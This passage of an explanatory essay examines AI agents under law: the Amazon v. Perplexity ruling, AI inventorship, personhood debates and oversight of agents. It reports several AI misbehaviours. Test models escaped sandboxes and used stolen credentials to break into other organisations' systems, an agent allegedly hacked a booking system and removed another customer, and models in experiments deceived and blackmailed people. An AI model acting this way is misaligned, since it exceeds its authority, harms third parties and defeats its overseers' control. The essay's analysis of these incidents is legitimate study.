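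Chesney had followed that decision. Smith said that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether the access was authorised. He found *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) somewhat closer. There a district judge held that a browser extension was not accessing Facebook when it collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The Assistant does more than collect data, but it too works through the user's browser.

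Smith also used the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in a civil case like Amazon's because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. If Perplexity was breaking in, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to make people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

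Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime statute failed for the same reason, though that reason is weaker here. The California statute also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission *causes* a computer to be accessed. A company whose servers choose where the Assistant goes on Amazon's site arguably does that. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the panel accepted that California defines access more broadly, but held that the question was still which person accessed the site or caused the access, and again decided that it was the user.

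The panel ruled narrowly. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote, and he left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site.

### Getting in by being nobody

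The ruling gave the Assistant no legal status, but that lack of status helped it gain access to the store. Suppose a customer gives her Amazon password to a human personal shopper, and Amazon tells him to stay out. The statute's "whoever" plainly covers him, and under *Power Ventures* her consent is probably not enough. If she uses the Assistant instead, she is the only person to consider, and she has an account. A program that is not a legal person can therefore go where an unwelcome human helper cannot, which is a considerable de facto capacity.

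It is a permission rather than a claim, much like Jane's freedom to look into her neighbour's garden. Amazon can still block the Assistant if it can detect it, and a footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that those terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who use AI agents in breach of its rules, but that nothing in the record suggests it has closed any over the Assistant. Amazon presumably does not want to lose customers who are trying to buy things.

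Contract law can be an effective substitute for the hacking statute. The data company hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won a Ninth Circuit ruling on that statute in 2022. But according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a district judge then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon's position is more awkward if only its customers have accepted the terms that the Assistant breaks, because it would then have to sue those customers or show that Perplexity had wrongly encouraged them to break their contracts.

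The result also exposes customers to some risk, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could accuse her of doing so without authorisation. *Van Buren* makes liability unlikely for an ordinary customer. In that case, a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database. Shopping from one's own account with a forbidden tool seems no worse. A user who sent an agent back to the site after Amazon had closed her account would be at much greater risk.

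### What Amazon stands to lose

Amazon's case was stronger than its defeat suggests. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout, but Safari does not choose which products to buy. Amazon noted that Perplexity had also likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The Assistant works inside password-protected accounts, where prompt injection could misdirect it, and a shop will struggle to guard against this if it cannot tell which visitors are AI agents.

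The panel thought the evidence of such risks was limited. It also gave little weight to the argument that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, because customers would blame the tool they had chosen. Amazon also has a commercial motive. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) observes that its store is designed to make people buy more than they came for, which does not work on an agent that buys one item and leaves. Amazon itself sends an AI agent to shop on other retailers' websites through its "Buy for Me" feature.

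On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) quotes Amazon's objection that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues before the district court, which could reach a different conclusion after hearing all the evidence.

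### If the agent runs on the developer's computers

Many AI agents run on remote computers rather than the user's own. ChatGPT's agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, and the Operator agent that bought Fowler's eggs used a browser on OpenAI's servers. If such an agent visits a shop that has banned it, the developer's machine contacts the shop directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that this design, or closer control by the developer, might lead a court to find that the developer had accessed the site.

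The user could give the same instruction and receive the same toilet paper in both cases, yet the developer might face a federal hacking claim in only one. The location of the machine may not be decisive, however. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, recalls the *Cablevision* copyright case, in which a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court treated the customers as the ones making the copies because they pressed the button.

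Wu would ask whose task the agent is performing. A developer whose agent carries out the user's task would normally share the user's permission to enter the site, but would lose it when using the agent for its own purposes. If a user sends an agent to buy paper and the developer also has it copy the shop's price list for resale, the developer needs its own permission for the copying. This is a better test than the location of a server, and it draws on agency law without treating the program as anyone's legal agent. Its weakness is that the shop never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests on its servers and get the rest through disclosure of evidence in a lawsuit, but few small retailers could afford to sue.

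### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Smith could leave intent aside, because the user had asked for the shopping. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for experiments, and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models used stolen credentials to get information they needed for their task (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations (Chan 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Some of the prompts had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

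These models had no outside user, so if they are tools, the obvious person using them is the company testing them. *Amazon v. Perplexity* therefore offers OpenAI and Anthropic little protection on the question of who accessed the computers.

The word "intentionally" makes the federal computer crime statute difficult to apply to AI systems. Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in 1986 to avoid punishing people who opened someone else's files by mistake. It now also protects a company whose software breaks into a computer without any employee intending it. An American company can commit a crime, but prosecutors normally have to prove that an employee had the necessary intent, and an AI model is not an employee. Delaware's draft presumption about an AI manager's intent would not solve this problem, because a state could not impose it on a federal criminal trial.

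The conviction of Robert Morris is a weaker precedent against AI companies than it seems. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that disabled much of the early internet, and a jury convicted him although he had not meant to cause the damage. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris had designed his program to get into other people's computers, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's engineers wanted their models to enter Hugging Face's computers.

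Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the OpenAI test was not reckless, because removing a model's safeguards is standard practice when testing its hacking abilities, and OpenAI had tried to contain the model. Even if it was, the statute's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access.

The argument will become harder to make with each incident. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker interviewed, compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. The comparison mostly supports making the company pay damages, since carelessness is enough for a negligence claim. It could also matter in a criminal case if engineers reran a test knowing that the model was practically certain to get out.

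Authorities have not tested this. In June, a White House order told the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then misuse it. Yet Mills (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, that OpenAI still faced no criminal charges, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the statute to "AI agent operators". Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but said in the summer that he would not sue for now (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs,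 *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

An incident in Australia falls between the two situations. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the user would probably be the person who accessed the system. But he intended only to get into a class, so he probably committed no crime under the American statute. Wu's test would not excuse the agent's conduct, because the user had no right to cancel someone else's booking and so could not share that right with the agent. The customer who lost her place would need a civil claim that does not depend on intent.

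### The inventor who said he wasn't one

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, wanted courts to recognise his AI systems as authors and inventors. One of his systems produced a picture of railway tracks called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His copyright application, quoted by the news site ArcaMax, named the "Creativity Machine" as the author and described the picture as "created autonomously by machine". He also filed patent applications for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming as the inventor another system, DABUS, which he believed had invented them.

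Thaler did not ask for the machines to own anything. He wanted the patents and the copyright himself, on the ground that he owned the machines. But these statutes trace the owner's rights back to the inventor or author, and courts in both countries held that a machine could not fill that place:

- **American patents.** The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that this means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.
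- **American copyright.** In March 2025 Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a unanimous appeals court in Washington that an author must be human. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but it measures copyright by the author's lifetime and provides for a surviving spouse and heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear this case too, in March 2026.
- **British patents.** In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions because he owned DABUS, as a farmer owns the calf of his cow.

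Like Smith, the judges in these cases refused the machine any status, but the practical result was the opposite. Smith could attribute the Assistant's shopping to a user who had asked for it. Thaler denied that he was the inventor, so the British judges had nobody to attribute the inventions to, and he got no patent. They said the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. In the American copyright case, he eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised the point too late for the court to consider it.

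Britain's 1988 copyright statute had already avoided the problem. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the statute treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. So Thaler could probably have claimed British copyright in his picture in his own name.

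## Could separate rules add up to legal personhood?

No court or legislature has clearly made an AI system a legal person. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that the government never released any documents to support this and that it was probably a publicity stunt. Software might still come to resemble a legal person as separate rules accumulate. The argument for this has four premises:

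- Programs already change people's legal relations without a human being reviewing each act.
- Legislatures and courts made the rules that allow this for other purposes.
- Courts and businesses keep extending those rules to more capable AI agents.
- Together the results come to resemble legal personhood, and they are hard to reverse.

Programs clearly have legal effects. Operator ran up a $31.43 bill, and State Farm's computer renewed a policy that no employee had decided to renew. Lawmakers wrote the older rules for other purposes, such as treating electronic orders the same as paper ones. This is less true of recent rules. UNCITRAL's delegates had AI in mind in 2024, and so do the officials behind Delaware's draft.

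Courts have extended the older rules unevenly. Singapore judges adapted the law of mistake to trading programs, but British and American judges refused to treat Stephen Thaler's machine as an inventor. Businesses move faster because they can let AI agents make payments without first getting a court's approval. None of these courts gave a program a right or a duty, so the results probably don't add up to personhood.

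### Whose capacities are growing?

The main objection to the argument is that attribution adds to the user's capacities, not the software's. With an AI agent, the office can buy paper at any hour instead of only when the manager has time to order it. But the contract, the paper and the debt all belong to the office, and the agent has no more rights or duties than the manager's telephone had. Adding more rules of this kind would not give the software any capacities, because each rule gives it none. DeMott's view that AI agents are tools leads to the same result.

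The contract and agency rules let software bind someone else, but not hold assets in its own name or owe a debt. Even under Delaware's draft, the company owns everything. Roman law similarly let slaves run shops and bind their masters, under rules that grew more detailed over centuries. But running a shop did not free a slave; that normally took a deliberate act by the master.

The objection assumes that the software has a user. If the founder of an office-supplies business dies and her AI agent keeps trading, nobody's capacities grow, but the agent gains nothing in law either. An unpaid supplier may have nobody to sue, which is a serious gap in accountability but does not make the agent a legal person.

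How far software is from personhood also depends on the definition. As Novelli, Floridi and Sartor explain in *AI as Legal Persons*, some lawyers think a single right or duty is enough, while others, like Kurki, look for a large set. A statute that gave AI systems a right not to suffer abuse would make them legal persons under the first definition, but would barely bring them closer to personhood under the second.

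Such a right would probably come from the debate over AI consciousness, not from contract law. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) regard that debate as a proxy for a larger argument about legal protection, and cite Anthropic's recent ban on abusing its models. A company's usage policy gives the models no legal right. A legislature that turned such a policy into a legal right would know it was doing something unusual.

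### The railway and the headnote

American companies offer better evidence that rights can accumulate without a clear decision. In the 1880s California let ordinary landowners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay, citing the Fourteenth Amendment, which was meant mainly to protect freed slaves but guarantees "any person" the equal protection of the laws.

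The Supreme Court ruled for the railway in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) because state officials had wrongly included the fences beside the track in their valuation. The Court's opinion therefore did not decide whether a company is a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment. But before the hearing, Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers not to argue that question, because the judges all agreed that the amendment's equal protection clause applied to companies. The court reporter, Bancroft Davis, put this in the headnote, the summary printed above the opinion.

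Three years later, Justice Stephen Field wrote that the Court had decided the point in *Santa Clara*. In 1906 the Court said in another case that a headnote is not its work, but by then the rule was well established. Liebman still cites *Santa Clara* in 2026 as authority that federal law recognises companies as persons.

Companies later won more constitutional rights, including the right to spend money on election campaigns in 2010. An ordinary statute cannot take these rights away. The rules that help AI agents are, in principle, easier to reverse. A state could amend section 14 of UETA next year, but online shops depend on it, and legislators would have to distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary website.

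*Santa Clara* was not simply an accident, because the railways had brought test cases for years. The headnote mattered because wealthy litigants were ready to use it. In an earlier case, the railways' lawyer Roscoe Conkling, who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment, told the Court that its drafters had companies in mind. Historians doubt this claim.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, companies were already legal persons in 1886. Legislatures had created them on purpose, and they had owned property and gone to court for centuries. Judges added constitutional rights to that existing status, which AI agents lack. Second, judges could justify a company's rights as protection for the people behind it. In 1809, for example, the Supreme Court let a bank sue in federal court based on its members' citizenship. But the people behind an AI agent can already go to court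 in their own names.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, think corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights. They mean this as a warning, because they think companies have used such rights at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects lawyers to argue for AI personhood from court cases about companies, since law develops by analogy. A developer could find that argument useful if it wanted to shift liability away from itself.

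### What judges have looked for

The law professor Nadia Banteka read American court decisions going back to 1809, recorded the conditions judges relied on when they treated an artificial entity as a legal person, and counted how often each condition appeared. She found no consistent approach. Judges mostly assumed the entity was a person and rarely explained why. She concluded that the decisions do not support personhood for AI systems and should also make legislators hesitate to grant it.

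Banteka's count is good evidence that AI personhood does not follow from existing cases. It is weaker evidence about what judges will do, because a court without a settled test has some freedom to decide differently. Banteka also opposes giving AI systems more rights as they become more autonomous. The forum post *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* reproduces a passage in which she warns that this could shield developers and users from liability.

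Novelli and colleagues also think courts are unlikely to grant AI systems personhood unless a legislature acts first. They expect that AI systems would need "de facto legitimacy", gained by exercising rights and filling social roles over a long period, before a court would grant personhood on its own. They acknowledge that the evidence for this prediction is limited.

This suggests that separate rules could more plausibly add up by making legal personhood easier to accept. Suppose people in San Francisco spend ten years buying from Luna's shop, working there and negotiating with Luna over late deliveries. The law would still treat Luna as a tool, but a proposal to let it sign a lease in its own name might no longer seem strange. A legislature or a court would still have to grant it personhood.

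### Acting without the status

Some writers think that the formal status of AI agents matters less than what they do. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who starts a company with a team of AI agents. One collects data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes financial forecasts for investors. They could breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead investors. Whoever is liable, the agents' behaviour either complies with the law or violates it, so Kolt calls them de facto "subjects of law".

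Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers" of law too, by buying licences and perhaps starting lawsuits, and eventually to help write and enforce it. But the licences would belong to the founder's company, and any lawsuit would need the company or another legal person as claimant. Kolt's term describes a practical ability that need not lead to a legal one. Still, if AI agents draft and negotiate most contracts and settle the disputes, people will depend heavily on them whether or not the law ever calls them persons.

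Lawmakers have regulated the conduct of AI agents without deciding what AI agents are. Kolt points out that recent safety laws in California and New York cover conduct by AI models that would be a crime, such as extortion, if a human did it. Legislators did not have to claim that a model can commit a crime.

In "A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose deliberately giving some AI agents part of the status of legal persons. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems, and they think societies can grant some of these without the rest. A court could then penalize an AI agent that has no owner without deciding whether it was conscious or giving it the right to vote.

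Maritime law shows that limited legal personhood can work. An American court can hear a claim against a ship itself and have it sold to pay the creditor, which is why Liebman lists ships among the nonhuman entities that already count as legal persons. Ships have long had this limited status without gaining the right to vote or marry. A similar rule would let an unpaid paper supplier bring a claim against the AI agent that placed the order, though the court would still need a way to reach the money in the agent's wallet.

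Others want to grant AI systems much more. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people do not share, which could lead to violent conflict. They argue that giving such systems rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts, would make people safer. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined an idea for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. If proposals like these succeed, AI systems will have gained rights because somebody openly argued for them.

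### The rights monster

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, want to refuse such rights from the start. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they consider two routes to personhood. One is the human route, which they think requires a conscious being that persists over time and can feel pleasure and pain. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious at all. If the systems were conscious, they think it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms rather than as individuals.

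The other route to legal personhood is the one companies took. Hoel and Aguirre warn that this route is a slippery slope, on which almost any right for AI leads to a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. People find it easier to see a person in a chatbot than in a company, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. They can also be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

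Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls Delaware's plan an obvious shortcut because companies already have many rights and an AI running one "inherits all those rights too". This is legally wrong. The rights stay with the company, just as a human-run company's property doesn't become the property of its head, and the Delaware draft lets the owner replace the AI agent. But a manager decides how the company uses its rights. An AI manager could give the company's money to a political campaign without any human approving the payment, which is close to what Hoel fears.

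The historical evidence is mixed on whether a few legal rights lead to many more. Companies went from owning property to funding election campaigns, while the legal status of ships has changed little. One likely reason is that companies had owners who gained from each new right and paid lawyers to seek it, whereas nobody stood to gain from giving ships rights such as free speech. AI agents are more like companies in this respect, because they have rich developers and can write legal briefs themselves.

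Hoel and Aguirre make four main recommendations:

- Lawmakers should avoid the slippery slope by not granting AI systems rights in the first place.
- Developers should build "qualiaphobic" AI, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it personhood wrongs nobody.
- A natural person should have control over every AI system.
- AI systems should be on a register, and courts should be able to read how they reached their decisions, so that nobody can use them to escape liability.

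The control and registration rules would help the paper supplier find someone to sue whether or not AI can be conscious, but the plan for qualiaphobic AI depends on knowing which designs could be conscious. Naaman and Pasquale think tests alone can never settle this, because people will always disagree about what the results mean.

The paper came out on 2 December 2026. In an early reply, a reader commenting under Hoel's post argued that corporate personhood had already gone too far and that AI would only give companies another way to exploit it. Alexander and Simon (2026) had given a more developed answer to the worry about control in October. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, they argue that American law would let the authorities switch off a dangerous AI system even if it were a natural person with a right to go on existing. Courts balance such rights against other people's safety, so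 they could allow a reversible shutdown that saved the system's state, with regular safety reviews. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

That is a good answer to the fear that rights would make AI systems impossible to stop, but it does not address the concern about votes and money, because an AI system could lawfully influence several elections before anyone had a reason to switch it off.

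### Europe's electronic persons

The European Union openly considered AI personhood and rejected it. In February 2017 the full European Parliament adopted its committee's proposal on "electronic persons", which asked the European Commission to study the new status as one of several options, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The status was meant to ensure that somebody paid for damage. The resolution described a smart robot as having at least a minor physical form, so a program like Operator would probably not have qualified.

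In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and that neither humans nor companies were a suitable model. The European Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI liability that instead started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and that their operators should pay for the harm the systems cause. Novelli and colleagues find that EU rules on data, liability and cybersecurity generally make AI personhood less likely.

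The word "person" drew objections that more technical rules have mostly avoided. UNCITRAL adopted its 2024 rules on automated contracting by consensus, although they would do far more for AI agents in everyday trade than an untested legal status for robots would.

### Orangutans, tractors and AI

Some American states have gone further than the EU and banned AI personhood by statute, although the first to do so were mostly concerned about animals and rivers. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". According to Liebman, Representative Tammy Nichols's first version denied personhood to "animals", a term that includes humans, so she introduced a corrected bill a few days later that also protected companies.

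Nichols told a committee about an orangutan that had supposedly arrived in Florida with legal personhood, and about a planned brothel in Texas that would have given workers' rights to robots. She admitted that nobody was seeking personhood for such things in Idaho. In the Senate, one supporter said that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The bill passed the House 50–17 and the Senate 30–5.

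Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes weather and astronomical objects. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and several opponents spoke about protecting the Great Salt Lake. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases for animals, sued in January 2025 to overturn the law, but a judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

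Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, later asked Nichols by email why Idaho had included AI. Nichols replied that AI personhood could cause confusion by giving machines the same standing as humans or companies "in courts and contracts". But the records of the debates show far more concern about farm animals and natural resources. As applied to AI, the Idaho and Utah bans are therefore close to being rules made mainly for other purposes.

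### What the bans leave alone

Suppose the office that ordered 1,000 boxes of paper is in Idaho. Under the state's version of UETA, the AI agent is a tool, and any contract is between the office and the supplier. The supplier does not need the agent to be a person, so the ban on AI personhood does not affect the $60,000 bill.

Utah's more precise text defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. It forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise that AI has it. If the quoted phrase means the whole set of rights, a court could still grant a program one or two, but if it means any right at all, the ban blocks even the limited status that Leibo and colleagues propose.

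On either reading, Utah's definition leaves out what Hohfeld called powers, which are abilities to change legal positions. An AI agent that binds the office changes the office's legal position without itself holding a right or owing a duty. The office might object that a judge who applied apparent authority to a program would be recognising it as a person. That would probably fail, because the judge could call the program a tool and reach the same result.

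The bans also leave company law mostly unaffected. When an AI agent runs a company, the legal person is the company, and both states kept personhood for companies. Liebman mentions an article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. That conflict is hard to find in the ban's text, which denies personhood to the AI without changing the company's status. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also notes that the bans do not settle whether an entity that is not a legal person can run a company.

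A ban would matter more if an AI agent were to be formally appointed as a manager. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that a corporation's managers must be human, but that any legal person can manage other types of firm. He proposes letting AI systems manage private firms of these other types. Idaho's ban would prevent this if the system itself had to be a legal person, but it would not prevent Bayern's method, in which the company follows the program's output without appointing the program to any position.

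The bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood, which Novelli and colleagues think judges are unlikely to do anyway. They also remove a possible remedy for creditors. If an ownerless AI agent failed to pay a supplier in Idaho, a court there could not treat the agent itself as the defendant, as it might a ship. A later legislature can repeal the bans by an ordinary vote.

### Bills that reach further

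According to AI Frontiers, legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood in twelve states since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. But Liebman writes that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Such a definition can be quite effective because it governs how judges read every state statute that uses the word. The courts in the *Perplexity* and Thaler cases faced this problem of interpretation.

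Recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare that AI systems are not sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding office in a company or bearing responsibility for harm. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has said that a talking donkey would still not be human, and relies on the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image.

The rule on company office is the only one that would clearly change what businesses can do with AI agents. Delaware's draft would let a company appoint an AI agent as its manager, but an Ohio company could not do so. A human manager in Ohio could still follow the AI agent's every recommendation. Courts also usually decide questions about a company's management under the law of the state where it was formed, so a Delaware company with an AI manager might still be able to open a shop in Ohio. The ban on owning property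 would change little, since an AI agent already owns nothing and needs only a private key to spend what is in a wallet.

Kalantry describes a different approach in California, where a recent law stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The law does not mention personhood, but it would defeat an argument like Air Canada's, that a chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. AI Frontiers also prefers narrower measures to a general ban, such as prohibiting AI voting or restricting AI systems' access to bank accounts and the stock market. A rule on bank accounts would affect far more AI agents than a ban on personhood, although an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could avoid it.

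## What does this mean for human oversight of AI agents?

Before UETA, a business that let its computers trade unattended risked having no contract, so it had a reason to have somebody check each order. Section 14 removed that reason, because an order that no human has seen can now bind a business as firmly as one a manager signed. Attribution gives the business a different reason to check, because it has to pay for what its AI agent orders and loses money if nobody catches a mistake.

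Suppose one order in 500 goes wrong, at an average cost of $2,000, so the expected loss is $4 an order. If checking an order takes the manager five minutes and costs the office $2.50, she should check. If a better model makes only one mistake in 2,000 orders, the expected loss falls to $1 and checking every order wastes money. A spending limit takes a minute to set and would have stopped the order for 1,000 boxes. Attribution therefore mostly encourages users to set limits and check unusual orders. It doesn't ensure that a person reviews every purchase, which is unnecessary for office paper.

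The same reasoning applies to AI systems that manage firms. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that potential liability to outsiders gives owners a reason to monitor such a system, and that owners should keep the power to remove it.

### When paying does not lead to checking

A trader who has only $5,000 loses all of it whether his agent runs up a debt of $6,000 or $60,000, so he has no financial reason to guard against the larger debt. The thinly funded companies that worry Zucca are designed to put their owners in this position.

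Other users can pay if they are held liable, but they can't monitor everything their agents do. Someone whose agent makes 3,000 small trades a day will not read them all. Liability makes using agents more expensive, which may persuade him to use fewer of them or to buy insurance, but it won't make him a better supervisor. If he launched the agent under a false name, creditors may never find him, so liability might not change his behavior at all.

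The office can set a spending limit but cannot retrain the model. If the agent misreads "10 boxes" because of a flaw in its training, only the developer can fix the flaw, and the developer's terms may cap its liability. The office could switch to a more reliable agent if it knew how reliable the alternatives were. Kolt would assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, which will often mean the developer.

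Attribution can even discourage supervision. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that agency law makes a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depend on control, so a company could escape liability by not controlling its AI agents. Agency law partly addresses this by also making a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

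### Supervising something fast and opaque

People who employ human agents reward them, watch them, and punish or dismiss them if necessary. Kolt's main argument in *Governing AI Agents* is that these methods work less well on AI agents.

A sales commission motivates a person who wants money, but an AI agent pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue. Developers could train an agent to care about its own funds, but it would then have a reason to favour itself over the user, which is the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which a bonus does not fix, rather than disloyalty. This emphasis on incompetence now seems less convincing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Anthropic experiments in which capable agents deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit prohibitions.

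Speed and scale make agents difficult to monitor. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A person spending one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them. Other AI systems can read them instead, but Kolt warns that these systems can fail in the same ways, and that a failure could do more damage once people rely on them.

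In some ways an AI agent is easier to watch than an employee. It can log everything it does, and its developer can read the intermediate reasoning it produces, although that reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Researchers can also run experiments on it that they could not run on a person.

Punishment is the weakest of the traditional methods. A fine or prison sentence does not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, and training it to value its freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off. The user can still switch it off, but Kolt notes that this may be very expensive when a lot depends on the agent.

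These difficulties concern pressure on the agent itself. Courts can still put pressure on people, provided they can find the right ones.

### The human in the office

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Her 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, covers Roman corporate bodies, modern companies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. An idol may own a temple's land, for example, but a person manages the land, and a court can summon that person.

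AI agents reverse this arrangement. They act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. Rajagopalan tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on three situations. In the first, the same firm builds and runs the agent. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known. In the third, neither can be identified, and all five doctrines fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. Personhood alone would not help, since it would give a claimant a defendant to name but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop.

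Delaware's draft partly passes her test, because a court could locate and question the company's human contact. But that person might not know why the agent wiped a customer's records, whereas a human company director can at least explain, or refuse to explain, her own decision.

Rajagopalan's plan for overseeing AI agents borrows from the rules on aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's whole life, and suspension. Anonymous deployers cause the worst problem but are the least likely to register. An unregistered airliner is hard to hide because it needs a runway, but an AI agent needs only rented computers and somebody willing to trade with it. The plan would therefore depend on hosts and merchants turning unregistered agents away.

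### A federal bill on shopping agents

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill's main purpose is to promote competition. It would let users appoint an AI agent of their choice to shop, post and manage accounts on large online platforms, and would require the platforms to give the agent access on fair terms.

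The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers. A company that provides agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could use the platforms' special interfaces. Each agent would have to:

- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, and stay within the user's directions and reasonable expectations
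- show the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records that the user can see
- obtain the user's specific, revocable permission before passing its authority to another company's agent
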